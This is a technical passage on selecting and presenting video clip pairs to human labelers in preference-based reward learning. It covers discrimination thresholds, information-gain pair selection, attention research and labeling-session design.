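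Showing the same video file twice isn't always a good control, because two clips that move in unison look like a trick. Two attempts by the same controller, with the cup in slightly different places, are less conspicuous.

### Agreement with a programmed reward

Some researchers have tested labelers on pairs of clips that differ by a known amount of return rather than speed. In *S-EPOA*, people compared 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each of several return differences. As the difference shrank, their answers agreed less often with the programmed reward.

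*CLARIFY* repeated the test with a robot arm that turned a dial or used a hammer, at return differences of 300, 100 and 10. It also tested a walking robot, at differences of 30, 10 and 1. Each difference again had 60 pairs, and people could skip a pair. The smaller the difference, the more pairs they skipped and the more often they were wrong about the rest. Both papers plot these rates but don't give the numbers.

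The researchers did the labeling themselves in both projects. They knew the tasks well, and the instructions followed the parts of the programmed reward. When labeling the walking robot, for example, they judged stability first, then speed and smoothness, then posture. Strangers with vaguer instructions would probably agree with the reward less often.

These tests also don't separate what people can perceive from what they prefer. A robot that has fallen and one that stands still may have similar returns but look nothing alike. A labeler may also see the difference between two clips clearly and still prefer the one with the lower return, as most volunteers did for some pairs in *Residual Reward Models*. Calibration pairs avoid this problem because labelers judge which arm is faster, and the correct answer doesn't depend on their preferences.

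In *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), people comparing clips of four-legged robots called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, and they were always right about larger differences. If they had been forced to guess on the pairs they couldn't distinguish, their accuracy on the most similar pairs would have been only a little over 60%.

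### How selection drifts toward look-alikes

Close pairs matter mainly because common ways of choosing pairs select them more often than chance would. The 2017 method, for example, shows people the pairs on which the reward models disagree most. *S-EPOA* proves that this favors segments with similar returns, assuming that the models' estimates of return all have random errors of the same typical size. Under that assumption, the models disagree more about which clip people will choose as the true difference in return gets smaller.

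The reason is the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steepest where the returns are equal. Suppose two reward models estimate the difference in return between two segments, and one is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1:

| True difference in return | Predictions that the better clip wins | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% and 73% | 46 points |
| 4 | 95% and 99% | 4 points |

The models are equally wrong in both rows, but the software would choose the pair with no difference. The proposition leaves out that, in practice, reward models also make larger errors about unfamiliar behavior, so disagreement can lead to useful pairs as well.

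*S-EPOA* measured the drift with a programmed labeler that couldn't distinguish two trajectories if their returns differed by less than 30% of the recent average. When the software selected pairs by disagreement, the labeler could distinguish only 24% to 36% of them, depending on the task. The paper's own method first trains the agent to perform a range of distinct behaviors, then picks the pair with the highest value of

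(1 + difference in expected return) × (1 + disagreement)

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This raised the share of distinguishable pairs from 24% to 46% for a walking robot trained to run, but only from 25% to 29% for a four-legged one.

The benefit of choosing uncertain pairs can be small even when labels are reliable. Adikari and colleagues used programmed labelers and compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. The uncertain pairs gave only a modest improvement.

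A second common method, volume removal, chooses the question that should rule out the most candidate rewards. Its score for a pair is

1 − (P_A)² − (P_B)²

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities that the labeler picks clip A or clip B, averaged over all the rewards that the software still considers possible. The score is highest, at 0.5, when both probabilities are 50%. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that two identical clips reach this maximum. Their theorem states that showing the same clip twice is a globally optimal question under volume removal, although the answer can't reveal anything.

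In their more realistic example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s splits the range in half, but the two speeds differ by 4%, which even practiced observers often misjudge. Volume removal still works in practice because the software usually fails to find the best-scoring question and picks a more useful one instead.

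### How much an answer is worth

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely and the answer is always right. If labelers are right with probability p, an answer is worth

1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits about which clip is better.

| Labelers are right | Bits per label | Answers needed for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
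| 55% of the time | 0.007 | About 270 |
| 75% of the time | 0.19 | 9 |
| 95% of the time | 0.71 | 1 |

An answer at 95% accuracy gives about as much information as a hundred answers at 55%. In 31,854 perceptual comparisons, Xing found that a label carried 0.33 bits about which option was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Response times also carried information about the size of the difference, so the software should record them.

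To choose pairs for training, *CLARIFY* learns from earlier answers which segments people find hard to compare, and favors pairs they should find clear. The researchers gave 100 answers per run about a walking robot, with three runs for this method and three for OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement.

| | *CLARIFY* | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Correct answers on those pairs | 87% | 67% |
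| Final return of the agent | 421 | 266 |

By the formula above, 100 questions yielded about 28 bits with *CLARIFY* and 4 bits with OPRL. The agent's return improved by a much smaller factor, and an agent trained on the programmed reward reached 830. The formula assumes that both answers were equally likely beforehand, which isn't true of many clear pairs. If the reward model is already 95% sure which clip is better, a 95% accurate label adds only 0.17 bits, slightly less than a 75% accurate label adds when both answers are equally likely.

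Picking only the clearest pairs can therefore make the robot perform worse. When *CLARIFY* did this in a test with programmed labels, the robot's success rate fell from 78% to 61% at turning a dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping an object into a target area. The researchers think the chosen pairs were too similar to one another.

### Questions that are open but easy

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain, which takes account of both problems:

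information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the uncertainty in the software's prediction of the labeler's answer. The second is how uncertain the labeler would be, averaged over the rewards that the software treats as possible. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, which means the software can't predict the answer but the labeler can give it easily.

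The speed example shows how this method differs from volume removal. Assume a labeler's return falls by 1 for every m/s of difference between the robot's speed and the speed the labeler prefers.

| Pair | H(answer) | Average H, given the reward | Information gain | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 m/s | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 8 m/s | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
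| A working robot and a fallen one | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |

The pair at 2 and 8 m/s tests whether the preferred speed is above or below 5 m/s, just as the pair at 4.9 and 5.1 m/s does. But people can easily see the difference between 2 and 8 m/s, and most will have a clear preference. Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same score. Both methods reject the last pair because everyone knows the answer.

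Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on people, with 15 participants for a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method chose them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, significantly so for the car and the throwing robot. In those two settings, participants then compared the behaviors from the two learned rewards and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

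The method has a weakness for clips because it calculates how easy a question is from the difference in return, without accounting for what people can see. If one gripper squeezes a cup much harder than another, and only some of the candidate rewards depend on force, the software will predict confident answers, but labelers who can't see force will guess. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person. The measured thresholds can correct the model, since the software can treat a difference as zero when it is well below the threshold or when the property is hidden.

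### What "about equal" adds

Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". They add a number δ to the Bradley-Terry formula, which they call the minimum perceivable difference:

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + b − a))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(picks A) × P(picks B)

where a and b are the returns of the two segments. With δ = 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the standard formula returns. With δ = 1:

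| Difference in return | Picks the better clip | About equal | Picks the worse clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Researchers can estimate δ by showing labelers pairs of identical clips. If labelers answer "about equal" for a share s of these pairs, the formula gives δ = ln((1 + s) / (1 − s)). A share of 80% gives δ = 2.2, and the returns would then have to differ by 3.3 for labelers to pick the better clip 75% of the time.

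In simulations, the extra answer reduced the number of wrong labels. It also helped volume removal, because identical clips no longer received the best score. Choosing pairs by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, with or without the extra answer.

Despite its name, δ is measured in units of return, not by what people can see. "About equal", like the "tie" button in 2017, therefore treats a difference the labeler missed as if it were unimportant. Labelers still need a separate "can't tell" button.

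Programs that stand in for labelers handle close pairs in several ways. The program in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives each segment half a vote when their returns are nearly equal. The one in *CLARIFY* skips the pair, and the one in *S-EPOA* answers at random. Half a vote is appropriate if the difference doesn't matter. Skipping is safer if people can't see the difference, and random answers are the most realistic if labelers have to choose.

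Skipped pairs can also help in choosing later pairs. *CLARIFY* uses them to learn which segments look alike to people. Kadokawa and colleagues train a program on them to predict whether people can judge a new pair. They also retrain the robot's controller from scratch after each update of the reward and compare it with earlier controllers, because successive versions of one controller tend to behave alike. The robot earns an extra reward for being easy to tell apart from its predecessors. Its weight is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the learned preference. The extra reward produces clear pairs but could encourage exaggerated movements, so a designer may want to remove it before training the final robot.

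### When close decisions are necessary

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one carries a loss of 1 − c, so the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer can work out c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

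Obvious cases don't help, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends a healthy one home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if all cases are like this, no number of decisions reveals c. Otherwise, to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p is roughly how densely the cases are packed around c, and δ is now the accepted risk of failure.

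The same reasoning applies to trade-offs in clips. Suppose a labeler would accept up to 6 extra seconds to avoid a spill. Pairs in which the clean attempt takes 1 second or 60 seconds longer show only that the limit is between 1 and 60 seconds. If the extra time is spread evenly from 0 to 20 seconds across pairs, about 74 answers are enough to find the limit to within a second with 95% confidence. If pairs near the limit are ten times rarer, it takes about 740 answers.

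The main version of this result assumes that people apply their rule without noise. Real choices near the limit are noisy, but pairs near the limit are still the most useful for finding it. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve, an answer to a pair that splits labelers evenly gives about five times as much information about where the limit lies as an answer to a pair on which 95% agree. The answer to the evenly split pair doesn't help rank its two clips, because neither clip is better.

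Laidlaw and Russell are therefore right when labelers can see what they are trading off, as with a spill and a 6-second delay, which are hard to choose between but easy to tell apart. When a choice is close because the clips look alike, the answers depend mostly on chance, and Bıyık and colleagues are right. The most useful pairs for setting the weights in a reward are close in value but look very different.

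The limit is harder to find when labelers ignore part of the clip. Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this needs about as many decisions as before. If the observer has to work out which signs the doctor uses, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The calibration test helps by showing which properties labelers can see at all.

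### Starting both clips from the same state

Two randomly cut clips differ in many ways at once. One arm may be faster, start closer to the cup and hold a different object. If both clips start from the same state, any difference comes from what the agents did next. A shared starting state also removes one source of disagreement between return and regret, because neither agent starts in a better situation.

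In one stage of its experiments, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) showed participants pairs of segments that started in the same place on a delivery grid and lasted three moves. *CRED* (2026) creates such pairs deliberately. It samples several rewards that could explain the answers so far, trains an agent on each, and runs all the agents in the same environment. It then shows the labeler the pair with the highest information gain. The agents behave differently because they were trained on different rewards, so the labeler's choice is direct evidence about which reward is right.

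The same start doesn't guarantee that only one property differs. Bıyık and colleagues propose subtracting a cost from the information gain:

cost = constant − largest difference in any property + second-largest difference

They scale the properties so that each varies by a similar amount. A pair that differs by 2.0 in speed and 0.3 in height gets a penalty 1.5 lower than a pair that differs by 2.0 in speed and 1.8 in height. They tested this penalty only on simulated users, so we don't know whether it makes people more accurate.

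A designer shouldn't use this penalty for every pair, because it steers the software away from the pairs that show how people weigh speed against care. It makes sense to start with pairs that differ in one property and add pairs with trade-offs later.

### Using the threshold to choose pairs

Once the thresholds are measured, the software can screen candidate pairs before ranking them. It drops any pair in which no relevant property differs by more than its threshold, then chooses among the rest by information gain. The screen has to use logged measurements of speed, distance or smoothness, because the learned return can fail to reflect what people see.

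Of 700 comparisons, a designer might let the software choose 550, draw 100 at random without screening, and use 50 for identical and obvious pairs. The random pairs are needed to judge how good the labels and the reward model are in general, because accuracy on pairs the software chose for being clear, such as the 87% in *CLARIFY*, is weak evidence of accuracy on the pairs it rejected. The identical and obvious pairs show whether false reports or lapses become more common, and repeating some pairs can test whether labelers are consistent.

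Fewer pairs will pass the screen as training goes on, because good agents behave more alike. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in their model, the software should stop asking when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify the effort of answering it. If the last ten versions of a robot arm differ in speed by 2% and labelers need a 5% difference to notice, a timer in the control software can still rank them for speed, and the labelers' time is better used on trade-offs they can see.

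## Directing and keeping the labeler's attention

A difference far above the threshold can still go unnoticed if the labeler is watching something else. Someone comparing two clips of a robot arm has two grippers, two cups and two elbows to follow, often for only a few seconds. A designer can help by arranging the videos well, pointing out important moments and keeping sessions short. But pointing out moments can also change which clip people choose.

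### Concentrating on one thing

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for 5 seconds. Afterwards, 46% of viewers said they hadn't seen the woman or the gorilla, even when asked directly.

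Half of the viewers watched a video in which everyone was partly transparent, but even among those who watched ordinary video, 33% missed the event. Harder counting raised the share of viewers who missed it from 36% with a single count to 55% with separate counts of bounced and thrown passes. Of the viewers who followed the team in black, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those who followed the team in white.

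In one experiment, 12 people watched an ordinary video of two teams passing basketballs and kept a single count of the white team's passes. Seven of them missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A labeler told to judge mainly how far a robot walks may miss a dragging foot in the same way. If the same share of labelers miss the foot and therefore pick the wrong clip, adding labelers makes a wrong majority more likely.

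Eye tracking can show whether a labeler looked at the elbow, but not whether they noticed anything there. Simons and Chabris describe experiments by Mack and Rock in which people judged a cross to one side of the point they were looking at, and about 75% of them missed an unexpected object that appeared exactly at that point.

People who say they noticed nothing may still have seen something. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a red line appeared briefly while people were judging a cross, and 29% reported nothing unusual. When asked whether the line had been on the left or the right, 64% of these people answered correctly, as expected if about 27% knew the answer and the rest guessed. Some later experiments included trials without a line, which showed that people are cautious about reporting what they saw. "Which arm touched the shelf?" is therefore a better question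 than "Did you notice anything unusual?"

Practice seems to help people notice unexpected events. In an earlier version of the basketball experiment, 6 of 28 people (21%) noticed the woman with the umbrella, but 48% did so after two practice trials. People who watched without counting anything always noticed her. Labelers might also benefit from watching some clips before answering any questions.

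### Finding a difference between two scenes

Comparing clips also involves noticing differences between them. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested this with 48 photographs. Each photograph alternated with a copy in which an object had moved, disappeared or changed color, and a blank screen appeared for 80 milliseconds between the two. Ten people, who knew there would be a change, watched until they could name it.

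The time people needed to find a change depended on how interesting the changed object was. Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Changes to things that at least three of them mentioned took 4.7 seconds to find on average, compared with 10.9 seconds for things that nobody mentioned, although the latter changes covered a slightly larger area. Some changes took 50 seconds. Without the blank screens, people needed only 0.9 seconds, because the change produced a visible jump that drew their attention.

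When two clips play side by side, a difference between them never appears as a jump. A designer can create one by alternating the clips' last frames in the same place on the screen, with no gap between them. If a cup ends up 2 cm further left in one clip, it will appear to hop. This works only if both clips have the same camera view and starting scene, and it draws attention to trivial differences as well as important ones.

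Naming the changed object beforehand also helped people find the change much faster, and it nearly eliminated the gap between interesting and uninteresting objects. Naming the wrong object slowed them slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A label such as "watch the elbow" should therefore help labelers find a difference, and should slow them little if the elbow turns out not to matter. However, the label could have more influence on which clip they choose.

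### Side by side or one after the other

When both clips play at once, the labeler has to divide attention between them. In a 1975 experiment described by Simons and Chabris, people watched a ball game and a hand-slapping game overlaid on one screen. They could easily follow either game alone but had much more trouble following both, even though the experimenters had halved the rate of events.

In *How many objects can you track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007), 12 people watched 16 identical circles move around a screen and found the highest speed at which they could track one or more chosen circles. This speed was 30% lower for two circles than for one. People could track up to eight circles if the circles moved slowly, but only one at the highest speeds. The 30% may not apply to clips, because labelers aren't likely to confuse one gripper with another. But fast movements are probably still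 the hardest to follow in both clips at once.

Placing the clips side by side may reduce the problem. According to Popovkina (2023), people can track nearly twice as many objects when the objects are split between the left and right halves of the visual field as when they are all in one half. The evidence is mixed for other kinds of judgment. Holcombe (2023) reports in *Attending to Moving Objects* that people can keep track of more positions than colors or shapes. A labeler who looks at the middle of the screen can therefore probably tell which gripper reaches the cup first, but has to look directly at a clip to see whether the cup tilts.

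What people miss also depends on where they are looking. Harrison and colleagues measured how much a slowly growing limb had to change before viewers noticed. The threshold was 6.9% when viewers counted the arm's own movements and 17.6% when they counted the movements of a small dot 11 degrees away, which is about 12 cm on a screen at normal distance. Part of this increase may be due to poorer eyesight away from the point of gaze.

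Playing the clips one after the other avoids dividing the labeler's attention but relies on memory. With 1.5-second clips, it also adds at least 1.5 seconds to each answer, or about 18 minutes over 700 comparisons.

A reasonable compromise is to play both clips together and then let the labeler replay each one alone. Which clip appears on the left, or plays first, should be random.

### What labelers found difficult

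In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm picked up a can and put it in a bin. The interface was modeled on the one from 2017. Afterwards, each person watched a recording of their own session and explained their choices.

Many of the labelers didn't know enough about the robot to decide what mattered. One at first considered knocking a can over a serious fault, because he thought the robot wouldn't be able to pick it up. After he saw the robot push a can over and pick it up anyway, he treated this as less important, but he had already judged other pairs by the old standard. Others couldn't tell whether the gripper's path was long, because they didn't know how long paths usually were.

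Labelers also missed details, such as a light collision between a can and the table. Three people were bored and mentally exhausted, although sessions averaged only 15 minutes, and one called the work "incredibly tedious." Many kept asking how many pairs were left.

All 12 people preferred the front camera to the other views, but they may not have been most accurate with it, since people can be wrong about which display helps them.

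### An interface that points out differences

FARPLS, the system that Lyu and colleagues then built, adds buttons under the videos that replay important moments, such as each collision, the pickup and the release. It also adds charts that show how an attempt compares with all the others. Labelers start with pairs of clearly different attempts, so that they soon see the range of behavior.

After the first 15 pairs, and then after every 10 more, the software repeats an earlier pair. If the labeler gives the same answer as before, the software displays a message praising their care. Otherwise, it displays a message suggesting a break and asking them to stay attentive. A progress bar shows which of the ten stages the labeler has reached.

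For each attempt, the software charts the feature that is most unusual, which means the one with the largest value of

|x − average| / standard deviation

where x is the feature's value in that attempt. Suppose the gripper's path is 1.2 m long on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A path of 1.5 m scores 3, and the software shows it if no other feature scores higher. This rule can pick an unhelpful feature, because it compares each clip with the whole collection and not with the other clip in the pair. If both paths are 1.5 m long, the labeler sees a chart of something on which the clips don't differ. A designer could instead show the feature with the largest difference between the two clips, measured in multiples of the discrimination threshold.

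In the experiment, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface with two videos and the progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs of complete attempts, plus ten repeats.

| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Time per pair | 12 s | 16 s |
| Easy to establish criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
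| Boring (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Confidence in the labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| May have overlooked details (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 3.90 |

The differences were statistically significant, except those in confidence and in the sense of having overlooked details. People using FARPLS didn't find the comparisons more mentally demanding.

Lyu and colleagues asked the 21 people who used the plain interface which features they had noticed. Eighteen had neglected power use and 14 had neglected contact force, but neither was visible in the videos, so paying closer attention wouldn't have helped. Seven had also neglected speed and six had neglected the time taken, both of which were visible. The plain-interface group rated their chance of having overlooked something about the same as the FARPLS group did, so asking labelers whether they missed anything is a poor check.

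#### Which part of the interface helped?

The two groups differed in the replay buttons, the charts, the order of the pairs and the messages, so the experiment can't show which of these made people more consistent. Participants rated the order of the pairs most helpful (6.2 out of 7) and the messages least helpful (5.1), but these ratings don't measure how much each feature affected their answers.

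Some of the gain may have come from easier repeats rather than better judgment. The software drew each repeat from the pairs the person had already judged, and early in a FARPLS session these were mostly pairs of very different attempts, which are easier to judge the same way twice. The messages may also have encouraged people to remember their earlier answers.

To learn what works, a designer can show four groups of labelers the same pairs of clips in the same random order. One group gets replay buttons and charts, one gets messages, one gets all of these, and one gets only the videos.

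### Consistent answers can be wrong

Suppose a labeler has a stable preference for every pair, and each answer matches it with probability p. If errors on the two viewings are independent and there are only two possible answers, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

because the labeler agrees with an earlier answer by being right twice or wrong twice. An agreement of 79% implies that p is 88%, and an agreement of 89% implies 94%. The participants could also answer "tie", so these figures are approximate.

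They also assume that every pair is equally difficult. If some pairs are obvious and the labeler guesses on the rest, 79% agreement means only 79% of the answers match the labeler's preference. The true share of matching answers is therefore probably between 79% and 88% for the plain interface and between 89% and 94% for FARPLS.

The higher consistency with FARPLS has to justify the extra time it takes. At the upper consistency figures of 88% and 94%, each answer gives 0.47 bits with the plain interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS. But people gave about 307 answers per hour with the plain interface and 221 with FARPLS, or about 145 and 150 bits per hour. FARPLS makes little difference by this measure, though it would still be useful if it helped people see things they had been missing.

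The consistency score can't show whether a labeler looked at the detail that matters. For example, the arm's elbow might brush a cup in 20 of 100 pairs, and that contact should decide the answer. A labeler who never looks at the elbow judges those 20 pairs by something else and gets half of them right. If the same labeler gets the other 80 right, they are right 90% of the time and perfectly consistent. A labeler who always picks the left clip is also perfectly consistent, unless the software swaps the two sides when it repeats a pair.

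To measure accuracy, a designer needs pairs with a known answer, such as the calibration pairs described earlier, or a second judgment made with replays and measurements. The final test is whether the trained robot behaves better. Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to train a reward model, so they couldn't test this.

### Revealing preferences or changing them

If people choose differently when an interface points out a collision, they may have missed it before, or they may now give it too much weight because the interface has a button for it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows how easily an interface can change people's answers. Participants compared a delivery vehicle's short routes on a grid. They first learned how many points each event was worth, so the researchers knew each route's true value and could measure how people judged it.

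In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither number. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their choices moved significantly toward whichever one they saw.

The researchers then tried methods that don't require knowing the reward during labeling. They trained ten people to judge by return and ten to judge by regret, and compared each group with ten untrained people. Both kinds of training worked. But when other participants applied the same training to a new game with different rules, only those trained on return were significantly more likely to judge as they had been taught. Those trained on regret, which is harder to calculate, said they were less able to focus. The researchers think these participants were tired from learning both the method and the new game.

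Changing the question had smaller effects, in groups of nine or ten people:

| Question | Intended basis for the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Return | Small but significant shift toward return |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points earned plus prospects at the end | Significant shift toward regret instead |

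The researchers asked the last question in a version of the game that included chance, where judging by prospects and judging by regret can produce different answers. So a designer can't assume that a new question has the effect its wording suggests.

Most of these changes improved the learned reward by making people's answers fit the formula better. They count as improvements because the participants already knew what everything was worth. In ordinary labeling, people are often still deciding what matters, as the man with the fallen can was, so an interface may influence their values as well as how they express them.

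A plain video already steers labelers toward whatever is large, central and moving, so the risk that highlighting will steer them too isn't a good reason to hide information. People interviewed for FARPLS said they would consider force and power use if they could see them. It is more useful to test whether people's answers depend on which feature the designer highlights.

A designer can test this by showing different versions of the same pairs to different labelers. Suppose the faster arm in each pair also bumps a cup:

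| Version | Labelers who choose the faster arm |
|---|---|
| Plain clips | 70% |
| Speed highlighted | 78% |
| Bump highlighted | 32% |
| Both highlighted | 35% |

With these invented numbers, highlighting the speed makes little difference once people know about the bump. Most of them had probably missed it, so their choices between the plain clips gave the wrong impression of what they want. To check that the highlight itself isn't changing the choices, the designer can also highlight something trivial, such as which arm passes closer to a mark on the wall. If this moves the choices by 20 points, people are responding to the highlight itself.

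To reduce the risk, the software should choose highlights by a fixed rule applied equally to both clips and use neutral labels, such as "contact" rather than "fault". Labelers can also answer once from the plain clips and again after seeing the highlights. Saving both answers shows which pairs the highlights affected, although some people may stick to their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves.

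### Planning a session

For 700 comparisons at 16 seconds each, the average with FARPLS, a designer could hold seven sessions of about 45 minutes:

1. Show about ten clips that cover the range of behavior, including typical faults, without asking for any answers.
2. Give ten practice pairs with questions of fact, such as "Which arm touched the shelf?", and show the correct answer after each. Correcting people's preferences would only teach them what the designer prefers.
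3. Show 100 new pairs in four blocks of 25, with a two-minute break between blocks and a count of the pairs that remain.
4. Add two repeats with the sides swapped and one obvious pair to each block.
5. At the end, ask which properties the labeler considered.

It also makes sense to repeat some of the first pairs later, because labelers may have changed their standards after seeing more of what the robot does. If many of the early answers change, the designer can replace them.

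The block length is a starting point to adjust. Lyu and colleagues calculated consistency over whole sessions, so their results don't show when people's answers began to get worse. Many participants found 115 pairs overwhelming, even with FARPLS.

Becoming faster is not in itself a sign of fatigue. Labeling times in both groups fell during the session as people got used to the task. Other signs are more informative, but each has another possible explanation:

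| Sign of fatigue | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers on obvious pairs | The labeler misunderstood the question |
| Answers before the clips end | The difference appears early |
| One side chosen far more often | Chance |
| More "tie" and "can't tell" answers | The pairs have become more alike |
| Reasons that mention only one property | The pairs differ in only one property |

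Even an alert labeler with no preference for either side will choose the same side at least 18 times in about 4% of blocks of 25. That should happen about once in the 28 blocks in this plan.

A single changed answer on a repeated pair means even less. Someone who is always 89% consistent has a 69% chance of changing at least one of ten repeated answers, and FARPLS would then prompt them to stay attentive. Reliably detecting a drop in consistency from 89% to 79% takes about 200 repeats from the first half of sessions and another 200 from the second half, or about 50 sessions combined at eight repeats per session.

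The obvious pairs can give an earlier warning. A labeler who gets two of them wrong in a row probably needs a break, and the designer should check the answers between those two mistakes before using them. To find out whether sessions are too long, the designer can show the same calibration pairs early to some labelers and late to others. If people are right 90% of the time early in a session but only 75% late, the sessions should be shorter.
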